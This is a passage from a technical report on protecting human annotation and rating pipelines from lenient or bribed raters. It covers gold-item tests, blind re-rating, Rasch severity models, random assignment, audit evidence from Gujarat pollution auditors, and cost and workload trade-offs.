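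### When the gold label is wrong

Liu and colleagues compared their reward model's choices with human labels in six datasets. In most datasets, the two matched on more than 90% of the items the model was surest about. Some of the remaining items would be unfair gold-standard tests for raters, and the team suggests that experts filter the model's candidates.

If even one of the ten "bad" gold items is really good, strict raters will pass it 90% of the time, and the platform will wrongly flag 6.5% of them instead of 1.2%. Such an item is fairly easy to find, because raters who do well on the other nine will nearly all be marked wrong on it. An expert should review any gold item that the best raters usually get wrong. If the label turns out to be wrong, the platform should rescore everyone who saw the item, even if it normally freezes old scores.

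*On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) is a useful guide to what the log should contain. It recommends that researchers record how they chose their gold items, how often the items appeared and what score led them to exclude a worker.

### Blind re-rating

In blind re-rating, the platform picks finished items, draws a second rater for each and presents the item to that rater as new work. The first rater can't tell which items will be re-rated, because the platform picks them after the first verdict. The second rater must not see that verdict, since peer reviewers in the randomised trial described earlier gave lower scores when they knew about a previous rejection.

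Re-rating takes many more verdicts than a gold test, because most approved items are good and the second rater also makes mistakes. If a fifth of the items are bad, a second rater drawn from the pool of 100 will reject about 11% of a strict rater's approvals and 21% of a lenient rater's. Suppose the platform re-rates 100 approvals for each rater and flags any rater who has 16 or more overturned. It will wrongly flag 8% of strict raters and miss 7% of lenient ones, which is worse than it would do with ten gold items.

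The test becomes much more accurate if an expert settles the disagreements. If the expert is always right and the platform flags raters with five or more confirmed errors, it misclassifies fewer than 1% of either type. The expert reviews only the 11 to 21 disputed items in each hundred.

If the platform audits approvals purely at random, most of the items it checks will be harmless. It can instead check a larger share of the high-risk approvals, such as items from a small queue, items that several people skipped before one approved them, and items that resemble a rejected one. Suppose it re-rates half of the high-risk approvals and 5% of the rest. To estimate a rater's total errors, it should count each error found in the high-risk group twice and each error found in the other group 20 times. Without these weights, a rater who drew many high-risk items would look worse than an equally strict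 colleague. The platform should permanently keep auditing a random share of the lower-risk approvals, because an attacker who learns the risk rules can write items that avoid them.

Re-rating may also deter bribery. If the platform re-rates 20% of approvals, there is an 18% chance that a second rater will contradict a bought approval of a bad item. In the model of colluding peer reviewers described earlier, deals broke down once the chance of detection exceeded 11.3%. However, that model assumes a heavy penalty, and one contradicted verdict is too little evidence to justify such a penalty.

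### Estimating strictness with a model

A statistical model can use all the verdicts at once, including those on items whose correct label nobody knows. The most common choice is the *many-facet Rasch model*, a standard tool for exams that several people mark. It assumes that

log(*P*(score *k*) / *P*(score *k* − 1)) = *θ*ᵢ − *δ*ₘ − *ρ*ⱼ − *τ*ₖ,

where

- *θ*ᵢ is the quality of item *i*
- *δ*ₘ is how hard it is to score well on question *m*, such as accuracy or clarity
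- *ρ*ⱼ is the severity of rater *j*
- *τ*ₖ is the extra difficulty of moving from score *k* − 1 to score *k*.

Software then finds the values that make the recorded scores most probable. For a single pass-or-fail verdict, the right-hand side reduces to *θ*ᵢ − *ρ*ⱼ with a suitable zero point. In the running example, a lenient rater passes a bad item with odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a strict rater with odds of 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.053. The lenient rater's odds are 28.5 times the strict rater's, so their severities differ by log 28.5 ≈ 3.35.

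In studies of hate speech, *θ* usually measures how hateful a comment is, so a "severe" rater is one who hesitates to call a comment hateful. That rater is lenient in the sense used here, so the sign of the severity estimate may need to be reversed.

The model assumes that this gap is the same for every item. If a strict rater would pass an item half the time, the lenient rater should pass it 97% of the time. A rater who is lenient only about confident medical language doesn't fit this pattern. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, also point out that the standard model treats all raters as equally consistent. They add a separate number for how well each rater distinguishes good items from bad, which would help identify someone who clicks at random. Language models used as raters may need a separate fit. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge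 Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one rating model to humans and another to language models.

### Linking raters through shared items

Suppose Ana judges only the first 100 items and passes 80%, while Ben judges only the next 100 and passes 60%. Ana may be more lenient, or her items may be better. Both explanations fit the verdicts equally well under the model, because adding the same amount to Ana's severity and to the quality of all her items leaves every prediction unchanged. If Carla judges some items from each set, her verdicts let us compare the two sets.

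Under random assignment, the platform can also assume that Ana's and Ben's items are equally good on average, so it can compare the two raters even if no shared items link them. Shared items still help because they remove chance differences in quality between the two sets.

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, used overlapping comments to link the annotators in the hate-speech dataset that Sachdeva and Boudol later used. They put the comments into groups of four that ranged from supportive to hateful, then placed each group in four batches so that four people would judge it. Every batch held five of these groups and six reference comments from a common set. The reference comments connected annotators who shared no other comment, and the mix ensured that nobody saw only mild or only extreme material.

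Kennedy and colleagues estimated that the severity scores were 94% reliable, meaning that only about 6% of the variation between annotators came from estimation error. Each annotator judged only 26 comments but answered ten questions about each, which is much more informative than a single pass-or-fail verdict per comment would be. The team then removed annotators whose answers indicated poor-quality work. An annotation platform can link its raters in a similar way through gold items and re-rated items, as long as raters from different teams or shifts see some of the same ones.

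### How strictness changed a ranking

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings of news summaries that OpenAI had collected. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models, for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. At least three raters were consistently lenient and at least three were severe. One of the severe raters also gave mostly middling scores.

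T5 had the highest raw average of the language models. After Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish adjusted for differences between raters, two models trained on human feedback ranked highest, ahead of both T5 and the summaries written by people. One of these two models had a lower raw average because severe raters had scored it.

The new ranking is tentative, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the work a proof of concept. Many summaries had only one rater, and the data couldn't support a single model covering all the sources. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish therefore fitted a separate model for each source, and scores from separate models are comparable only if their scales share a zero point.

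They also suggest flagging raters below the 2.5th or above the 97.5th percentile of severity. This rule flags about 5% of raters even if everyone is acceptably strict. In the pool of 100, it would flag only two or three of the ten lenient raters. A fixed limit on the estimated pass rate for bad items suits this defence better.

### Strictness that drifts

A rater's strictness can change during a project. Mignemi and colleagues mention learning, fatigue, and the influence of the previous item, since a mediocre answer may look good after a terrible one. Their model includes a term for each rater's reaction to the previous item and a smooth curve for changes in how well raters distinguish good from bad. Random assignment already blocks one way of exploiting the previous item's influence, because an attacker who submits several terrible items just before the important one can't make the same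 rater see them in that order.

The platform can detect drift by comparing each rater with the rest of the pool over the same period. If a rater judges 200 items a week and passes 80% of them, the difference between two weekly rates has a standard error of 4 points, so a shift of 5 points could easily be chance. Comparing two five-week periods instead reduces the standard error to 1.8 points, but the drift may have continued for weeks before anyone notices.

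Comparing raters with one another won't detect a shift in which the whole pool becomes more lenient, for instance because a client wants faster work. The platform can check for this by reusing gold items from the start of the project, but raters are most likely to recognise those items. It could keep a separate reserve of gold items for this check and show each one only to raters who haven't seen it.

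### Honest minority views

Re-rating can make an honest minority view look like leniency. If one rater in five finds a certain kind of joke acceptable, a randomly chosen second rater will overturn that rater's approval about 80% of the time.

Kennedy and colleagues argue that raters don't have to agree with each other, as long as each one is consistent. The model can then adjust for their severity, and the project can keep them. However, the adjustment removes each rater's tolerance from the final score, so a project that wants its data to represent a range of views should publish the individual verdicts as well as the adjusted scores.

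The platform can also avoid treating dissent as an error. It should use gold items only where the written guidelines settle the answer. When an expert reviews a disagreement, the expert should check whether the guidelines forbid the item, whatever most raters think. If the guidelines don't cover the item, the project needs to clarify them or accept both verdicts.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

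The best field test of random assignment combined with audits comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. These plants had to submit yearly pollution reports from private auditors, whom they normally chose and paid themselves. An auditor with a reputation for leniency could therefore expect more business. For a randomly selected half of the plants, the researchers made four changes:

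- They assigned the auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that firm.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings matched the engineers' readings.

Duflo and colleagues also had engineers check some of the other plants, where auditors worked under the old rules. These auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported 93% of plants as compliant, but the engineers measured levels above the limit at 59%. The four changes reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

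Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extreme readings influenced the average, and limiting their effect shrank the reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues present evidence that these readings were genuine.

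The experiment can't show how much random assignment contributed, because every plant in the treatment group received all parts of the treatment together. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some parts would work alone. Plants that could still choose their auditors would have favoured lenient ones despite the checks. Without checks, a plant could still have bribed an auditor who received a higher fee.

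Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, although the researchers didn't randomise its timing. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the share of readings they reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come merely from hiring more honest auditors.

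Annotation platforms that already pay raters centrally and don't let submitters choose them should expect a smaller gain. A pollution reading is also easier to check than a judgement about a borderline answer. But the package worked even though the plants knew who their auditor was, so checks and accuracy pay may give some protection when raters' names leak.

### What to do with a flagged rater

A flag from ten gold items is a reason to test the rater again. With ten new gold items, a strict rater will fail both tests about one time in 7,600, while a lenient rater will fail both 98% of the time. The platform should also check the rater's past work. If a fifth of a lenient rater's 200 items were bad, about 24 bad items would have passed. Having strict raters re-rate all of the rater's 168 approvals would catch about 23 of them but also wrongly reject about 14 good items, so an expert should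 settle the disagreements.

The table shows how different responses would change the pool of 100. It assumes that the platform has flagged all ten lenient raters and, by mistake, one strict rater.

| Response | Bad items that pass | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10.5% | None |
| Retrain, and half of the lenient raters become strict | 7.75% | Training time |
| Limit the flagged raters together to 5% of each draw | 7.5% | 7% more for each of the others |
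| Remove them and hire replacements who are as lenient as the original pool | 5.6% | Recruitment and training |
| Remove them without replacement | 5% | 12% more for each of the others |
| Have an unflagged rater confirm every approval they give | 4.75% | About 9 extra verdicts per 100 items |

Retraining suits a rater who has misunderstood the guidelines. In Khan's system, a reviewer returns flawed work with written comments, and the annotator corrects it. When explaining a failed gold test, the platform should use retired examples, since feedback on current ones would reveal them. Retraining won't help with a bribed rater, who already knows the correct answer.

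Adding a second rater works well where qualified people are scarce, because the platform keeps the flagged rater's skills. It lets through slightly fewer bad items than removing the flagged rater does, since each item still has to get past that rater. However, a good item that goes to a flagged rater needs two approvals, so its chance of passing falls from 90% to 81%.

A group cap is better while the evidence is uncertain. It limits the harm from a lenient rater without removing an innocent one, and the platform can lift the cap after a better result. Removal is better for clear cases of bribery or random clicking. In a small queue, though, removing one of four raters gives each of the others a third more work and makes it easier for an attacker to guess who will get an item. Replacements also have no record, so the platform should give them more gold items in their first weeks than it gives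 established raters.

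## What it costs an annotation pipeline

Assigning raters at random costs almost nothing. A platform mainly pays for having several people judge each item and for checking their verdicts. Annotation may also be slower or of lower quality if the rater drawn is busy, new to the topic or less suited to the item.

### An illustrative budget

Suppose a project has 100,000 items, each judgement takes 30 seconds, and raters earn $25 an hour. Each judgement then costs about 21 cents. The project collects three ratings per item, hides 15,000 gold judgements among them and re-rates 5,000 approved items.

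| | Judgements | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First rating of every item | 100,000 | $20,800 |
| Second and third ratings | 200,000 | $41,700 |
| Gold judgements | 15,000 | $3,100 |
| Re-ratings | 5,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | 320,000 | $66,700 |

The two kinds of check add 6.7% to the cost of three ratings, and the second and third ratings cost ten times as much as the checks. The proportions are the same for more expensive raters. If doctors earned $120 an hour and took five minutes per item, rating every item once would cost $1 million, rating every item three times would cost $3 million, and the checks would add $200,000.

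The table leaves out the cost of the experts who make the gold items and settle disagreements. If the project uses 500 gold items 30 times each, and an expert paid $120 an hour spends 15 minutes making each one, the gold items cost $15,000. Re-rating 5,000 approvals in the running example produces about 600 disagreements, which cost another $6,000 to settle at five minutes each. This brings the total cost of checking to about $25,000, still less than the cost of the extra ratings. But if raters learn to recognise gold items so quickly that each must be retired after five uses, the project needs 3,000 of them, which cost $90,000. Checking is cheap only if gold items last, or if trusted staff produce them during other work, as in Khan's system.

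### Stopping when two raters agree

If the first two raters agree, they have already decided a majority of three, so the platform needs a third only when they differ. If each rater passes an item with probability *r*, the first two differ with probability 2*r*(1 − *r*). In the running example they differ on about 18% of items, so the average item needs 2.18 ratings. The final decisions are exactly as accurate as with three ratings, and the bill falls from $62,500 to $45,400, but disputed items have to wait for another draw.

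The next table compares the options when a fifth of the items are bad and nobody is steering them to lenient raters. It includes the experts' time and is based on the optimistic assumption that the checks find all ten lenient raters early and strict raters replace them.

| Arrangement | Cost | Bad items passed, out of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One rating, no checks | $20,800 | 2,100 |
| One rating, with checks | $46,000 | 1,000 |
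| Two ratings, and a third if they differ | $45,400 | 615 |
| Three ratings every time | $62,500 | 615 |
| Two ratings, a third if they differ, with checks | $70,200 | 145 |

The extra ratings stop more bad items here than the checks do, for about the same money. With doctors as raters, however, the checks cost about $220,000 and the extra ratings $1.2 million, so a project on a tight budget would probably start with the checks. The checks also benefit later projects, because the lenient raters are gone. A project that relies only on majority votes will not find out which raters are lenient or bribed.

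### What more raters do for reliability

Redundancy is also useful in evaluation, where developers want to know whether one model is really better than another. Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology have studied how to divide a fixed number of ratings between more items and more raters per item.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, fitted a simulator to human ratings from real datasets. It generated answers for a set of human raters, for a model that answered just as people do, and for a second model whose answers included some random noise. The team then looked for the smallest ratings budget at which a statistical test could reliably detect that the first model was better. They scored the models in several ways, including accuracy, which compares only the most common answers, and total variation, which compares the full spread of answers.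 The table gives the smallest budget that worked and the best number of raters per item within it.

| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive texts, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
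| Job tweets, five possible answers | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 possible answers | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of the work for practitioners, Korn and Welty (2026) warn that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few. They say that projects often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough. The table shows this advice is mainly for projects that need to capture the range of opinion. For accuracy, one or two raters per item worked best in four of the five cases, and Korn and Welty also say that extra items improve accuracy more than extra raters do.

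At 120 raters per item, 1,000 ratings cover only about eight comments, which can't represent the many kinds of harm a safety test should include. The figure of 1,000 also applies to a fairly large difference between the models, with a 30% share of noise in the worse one. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) simulated numerical ratings and smaller differences. With 1,000 items, detecting a difference in average error required at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in all, which would cost about $5,200 at 21 cents each.

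Raters' habits further increase the number of ratings needed. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) resampled real ratings while tracking who gave them. On the chatbot conversations, with 20% noise in the worse model, even 50,000 ratings were too few to detect the difference in accuracy. Ignoring which rater gave which answer made 25,000 appear to be enough.

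All these results come from simulation, and Pandita and colleagues did not collect new data to test their recommendations. The results still help to separate two reasons for collecting several ratings per item, which are to compare models accurately and to stop an attacker from getting a particular item approved. In a model comparison, one rater's mistake on one item has little effect on the average, so paying to rate a new item is often more useful than paying for a second rating of the same item. An attacker who wants a particular item approved gets the full benefit of a mistake on that item. A platform that needs only majority verdicts should therefore decide whether to pay for a second and third rating based on how much harm a wrong approval could do.

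### Whether a poorer match harms the verdict

A cap of 0.5 lowered the match score by 9.2% in the ICLR test described earlier, but a match score only predicts how well someone will judge. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) tested how capped random assignment affected reviewers' expertise at two venues that had used it. The first was a 2021 workshop on differential privacy (TPDP), which assigned 95 papers to 35 reviewers with a cap of 0.5. The second was the AAAI 2022 conference, where the study covered the assignment of 8,450 papers to 3,145 senior reviewers with a cap of 0.52.

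Saveski and colleagues wanted to know how expert the reviewers would have been under a different rule, such as best match. They had only the reviews from the assignment that took place, but they knew how likely each pairing had been. They could therefore weight each review by

*wᵢ* = (probability of pairing *i* under the other rule) / (probability of pairing *i* under the actual rule),

and average the weighted expertise scores. Suppose four papers each had a best-matched reviewer and a second choice, with a probability of 0.5 each. The draw gave two papers their best match, and those reviewers rated their expertise at 4 and 3. The other two papers got their second choice, who reported 3 and 2. The actual average is 3. Under best match, the first two pairings would have been certain, so they count double, and the other two would never have happened, so they count zero. The estimate for best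 match is (8 + 6)/4 = 3.5.

Like the weights for comparing raters, these weights fail for pairings that had no chance of occurring. For such pairings, Saveski and colleagues calculated a range, which was widest when they assumed that the missing scores could be anything from the lowest to the highest possible. They narrowed it in two ways, by assuming that a pairing no worse than another on every part of the match score would have at least as much expertise, and by assuming that similar pairings would have similar expertise. The first assumption held for about 80% of the comparable pairs they could check at TPDP and 76% at AAAI, so it is reasonable but far from exact.

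Removing the cap would not have raised reported expertise significantly at TPDP, and looser caps of 0.6 and above would have raised it only slightly at AAAI. Basing TPDP's match scores more on text comparison and less on reviewers' bids would have raised expertise significantly. A platform worried about quality might therefore gain more from improving its match scores than from dropping the cap.

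This result is encouraging for caps around 0.5, but it isn't conclusive for annotation. Saveski and colleagues measured reviewers' self-reported expertise, and someone who misses a fault may not know it. They also considered no cap below 0.4, whereas the pool of 100 needs a cap of 0.2 or less for good protection against even one or two lenient raters. A platform can run a better test by applying the same weights to its raters' accuracy on gold items. The draw log already contains the probabilities, so the test needs no new judgements if the gold items go through the same draw as ordinary ones.

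Random assignment may still be worth a modest loss of accuracy. If poorer matches made strict raters pass 7% of bad items instead of 5%, a uniform draw would let through 12.3% instead of 10.5%, still well below the 60% that an attacker gets through by choosing a lenient rater.

### Waiting for the drawn rater

When items go to the first free rater, a busy pool of 100 can start on almost every item at once. If the platform draws a rater first and the item waits for that person, each rater has a separate queue. With items arriving at random and judgements varying in length, a standard queueing formula puts the average time from draw to verdict at

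*s* / (1 − *u*),

where *s* is the average time per judgement and *u* is the share of working time the rater is busy. For 30-second judgements and raters who are busy 80% of the time, that is 2.5 minutes. A panel of three has to wait for its slowest member, which takes about 4.6 minutes. If raters are busy 90% of the time, both figures double. For doctors who need five minutes per item and are busy 80% of the time, the figures are 25 and 46 minutes.

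Shifts cause much longer delays. Suppose raters work eight hours a day and their shifts are spread evenly around the clock. If the platform draws from the whole workforce, an item waits an average of 5.3 hours for one rater to be at work, and about ten hours until all three members of a panel have been at work. The platform can still make timing harder to exploit if it draws from everyone who is at work or will start within four hours. That pool includes half the workforce and reduces the average wait for one rater to 40 minutes.

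These delays matter for a live moderation queue but hardly at all for training data that developers will use next month.

### Breaking up batches

Raters often work faster when consecutive items are about the same topic, since they can keep the same guideline in mind. If each change of topic added six seconds and every item brought a change, 300,000 judgements would take an extra 500 hours, or $12,500. If raters received batches of 20 items on one topic, the added cost would fall to about $600. The six seconds are a guess, so a platform should time its own raters before deciding.

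Batches can restore some of the attacker's advantage if they keep one submitter's items together, because a single lucky draw then sends all 20 items to a lenient rater. The platform can prevent this by limiting each batch to one item per submitter. Each of a submitter's items then gets its own draw, and raters keep most of the speed they gain from batching.

Batches also make evaluation data less informative. In the 2026 study by Pandita and colleagues, toxic comments came in batches of 20, and the same raters judged every comment in a batch. When the analysis kept those batches together, detecting a difference in accuracy took 2,500 ratings instead of 500. Several other measures needed twice as many. The study resampled one dataset in two ways rather than collecting ratings with and without batches, so it can't show how much a platform would save by splitting them. Its results suggest that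 a project should count the extra ratings before concluding that batching saves money.

### Workload and disturbing material

In the illustrative budget, 100 raters share 300,000 ordinary judgements, or 25 hours of work per rater. A uniform draw divides the work evenly over the whole project, but a rater who expects 100 items on a given day may easily get 90 or 110. Raters can't pick the quick items, so hourly pay is fairer than a fixed price per item.

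Random assignment also exposes more people to disturbing material. Suppose 2% of the items, or 2,000, contain graphic violence or abuse. If each is rated three times, raters will view such items 6,000 times in total. A specialist team of ten would see 600 each, while random assignment across all 100 raters would give each about 60. Neither option is obviously better. Spreading the items protects the specialists from heavy exposure, but it upsets people who did not expect such work and may have no training or support for it.

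The platform can cut the total number of viewings to about 4,400 by stopping when two raters agree on an item. It should also choose gold items that are less unpleasant to read. Items that the guidelines plainly forbid make good tests, but they are often the most unpleasant, and dangerous medical advice tests a rater's strictness as well as a description of torture does.

If 30 of the 100 raters agree in advance to see disturbing material and the platform draws only from them, each will see about 200 disturbing items under the three-rating rule. Volunteers may be harder to shock and therefore more lenient, so the platform should test them separately on this material. A daily limit for each rater is also sensible, but an attacker could flood the queue with disturbing items until the strict raters reach their limit. New items should therefore wait until the next day when few raters remain.

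### Small pools

The TPDP workshop is the closest measured case to a small queue, such as one for a rare language or classified material, and a cap of 0.5 worked well with its 35 reviewers. But all its papers were on one specialised subject, so one reviewer could probably replace another quite easily. A queue with four raters leaves much less room for randomisation, since any panel of three leaves out just one person.

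Suppose a queue has four raters, one of them lenient. The lenient rater passes the usual 60% of bad items, and the others pass the usual 5%. The platform could delay items until more raters are available, borrow raters from elsewhere, or have a second-stage rater from another pool confirm each approval. In the table, borrowed and second-stage raters work from a translation and pass 20% of bad items because they miss some of the meaning. All raters pass 90% of good items.

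| Arrangement | Bad items that pass | Good items that pass | Judgements per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one of the four | 18.75% | 90% | 1 |
| Delay until six more strict raters are at work, then draw one of ten | 10.5% | 90% | 1 |
| Borrow six raters who use a translation, then draw one of ten | 19.5% | 90% | 1 |
| Draw three of the four, majority decides | 4.6% | 97% | 3 |
| Draw one of the four, then have a translation reader confirm approvals | 3.75% | 81% | 1.76 |

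If the other raters are off shift, the simplest remedy is to delay the item until they return, but delay doesn't help when only four people on the platform can read the language.

Borrowing raters makes it harder to predict who will get an item, because each person's chance of getting it falls from 25% to 10%. But it lowers the pass rate for bad items only if the borrowed raters pass fewer of them, on average, than the original four do. Borrowed raters who rely on a translation may not pass fewer. For classified material, borrowed raters also need clearance, which the platform has to arrange in advance.

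The second stage stops slightly more bad items than a panel of three and needs fewer judgements. It is also less affected if the platform has misjudged its raters. If two of the four are lenient, the panel of three lets through 22% of bad items and the second stage 6.5%. However, the second stage rejects almost a fifth of the good items. The platform can send its rejections to another of the four raters or to an expert, which recovers many of those good items but requires some extra judgements. For classified items, the second rater might see a version with the secret details removed, if the remaining text is enough to judge.

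### A tiered design

Few projects need the full defence for every item. A false "safe" label on instructions for making a poison could do great harm, unlike a mislabelled holiday photograph. The platform can therefore sort items by the harm a wrong approval would cause and spend most of its money on the dangerous ones.

| | Routine items | High-stakes items |
|---|---|---|
| Draw | Uniform, among qualified raters at work | Capped at 0.2 or lower, with a group cap on suspected lenient raters |
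| If the drawn rater is busy | Draw again among free raters | The item waits |
| Ratings | One | Three, or two and a third if they differ |
| Checks | Gold items and about 1% of approvals re-rated | Gold items and about half of approvals re-rated |
| Small queues | A second rating for some approvals | A second stage from another pool |

Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 items are high-stakes and get three ratings each, and the project keeps the same 15,000 gold judgements and 5,000 re-ratings. It needs 140,000 judgements instead of 320,000, and pays raters $29,200 instead of $66,700. Of the 2,000 bad high-stakes items, about 60 get through the panels, the same as before. But about 1,900 bad routine items pass instead of 550, until the checks find the lenient raters. If that is too many, the platform can give more routine items a second rating.

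Test sets that measure how people disagree need a separate rule, under which the platform draws more than ten raters per item from all the groups whose views matter.

An attacker will try to get a dangerous item labelled as routine, so the platform must choose the tier itself. It can move items to the high-stakes tier when they show the same warning signs it uses to pick approvals for re-rating. It can also send a random 5% of routine items through the high-stakes process. In this project, that means 4,500 items and about $1,900 in extra ratings. A single mislabelled item would still escape this check 95% of the time, but the platform can use the sample to estimate how many dangerous items end up in the routine tier. If there are many, it should tighten its sorting rule.
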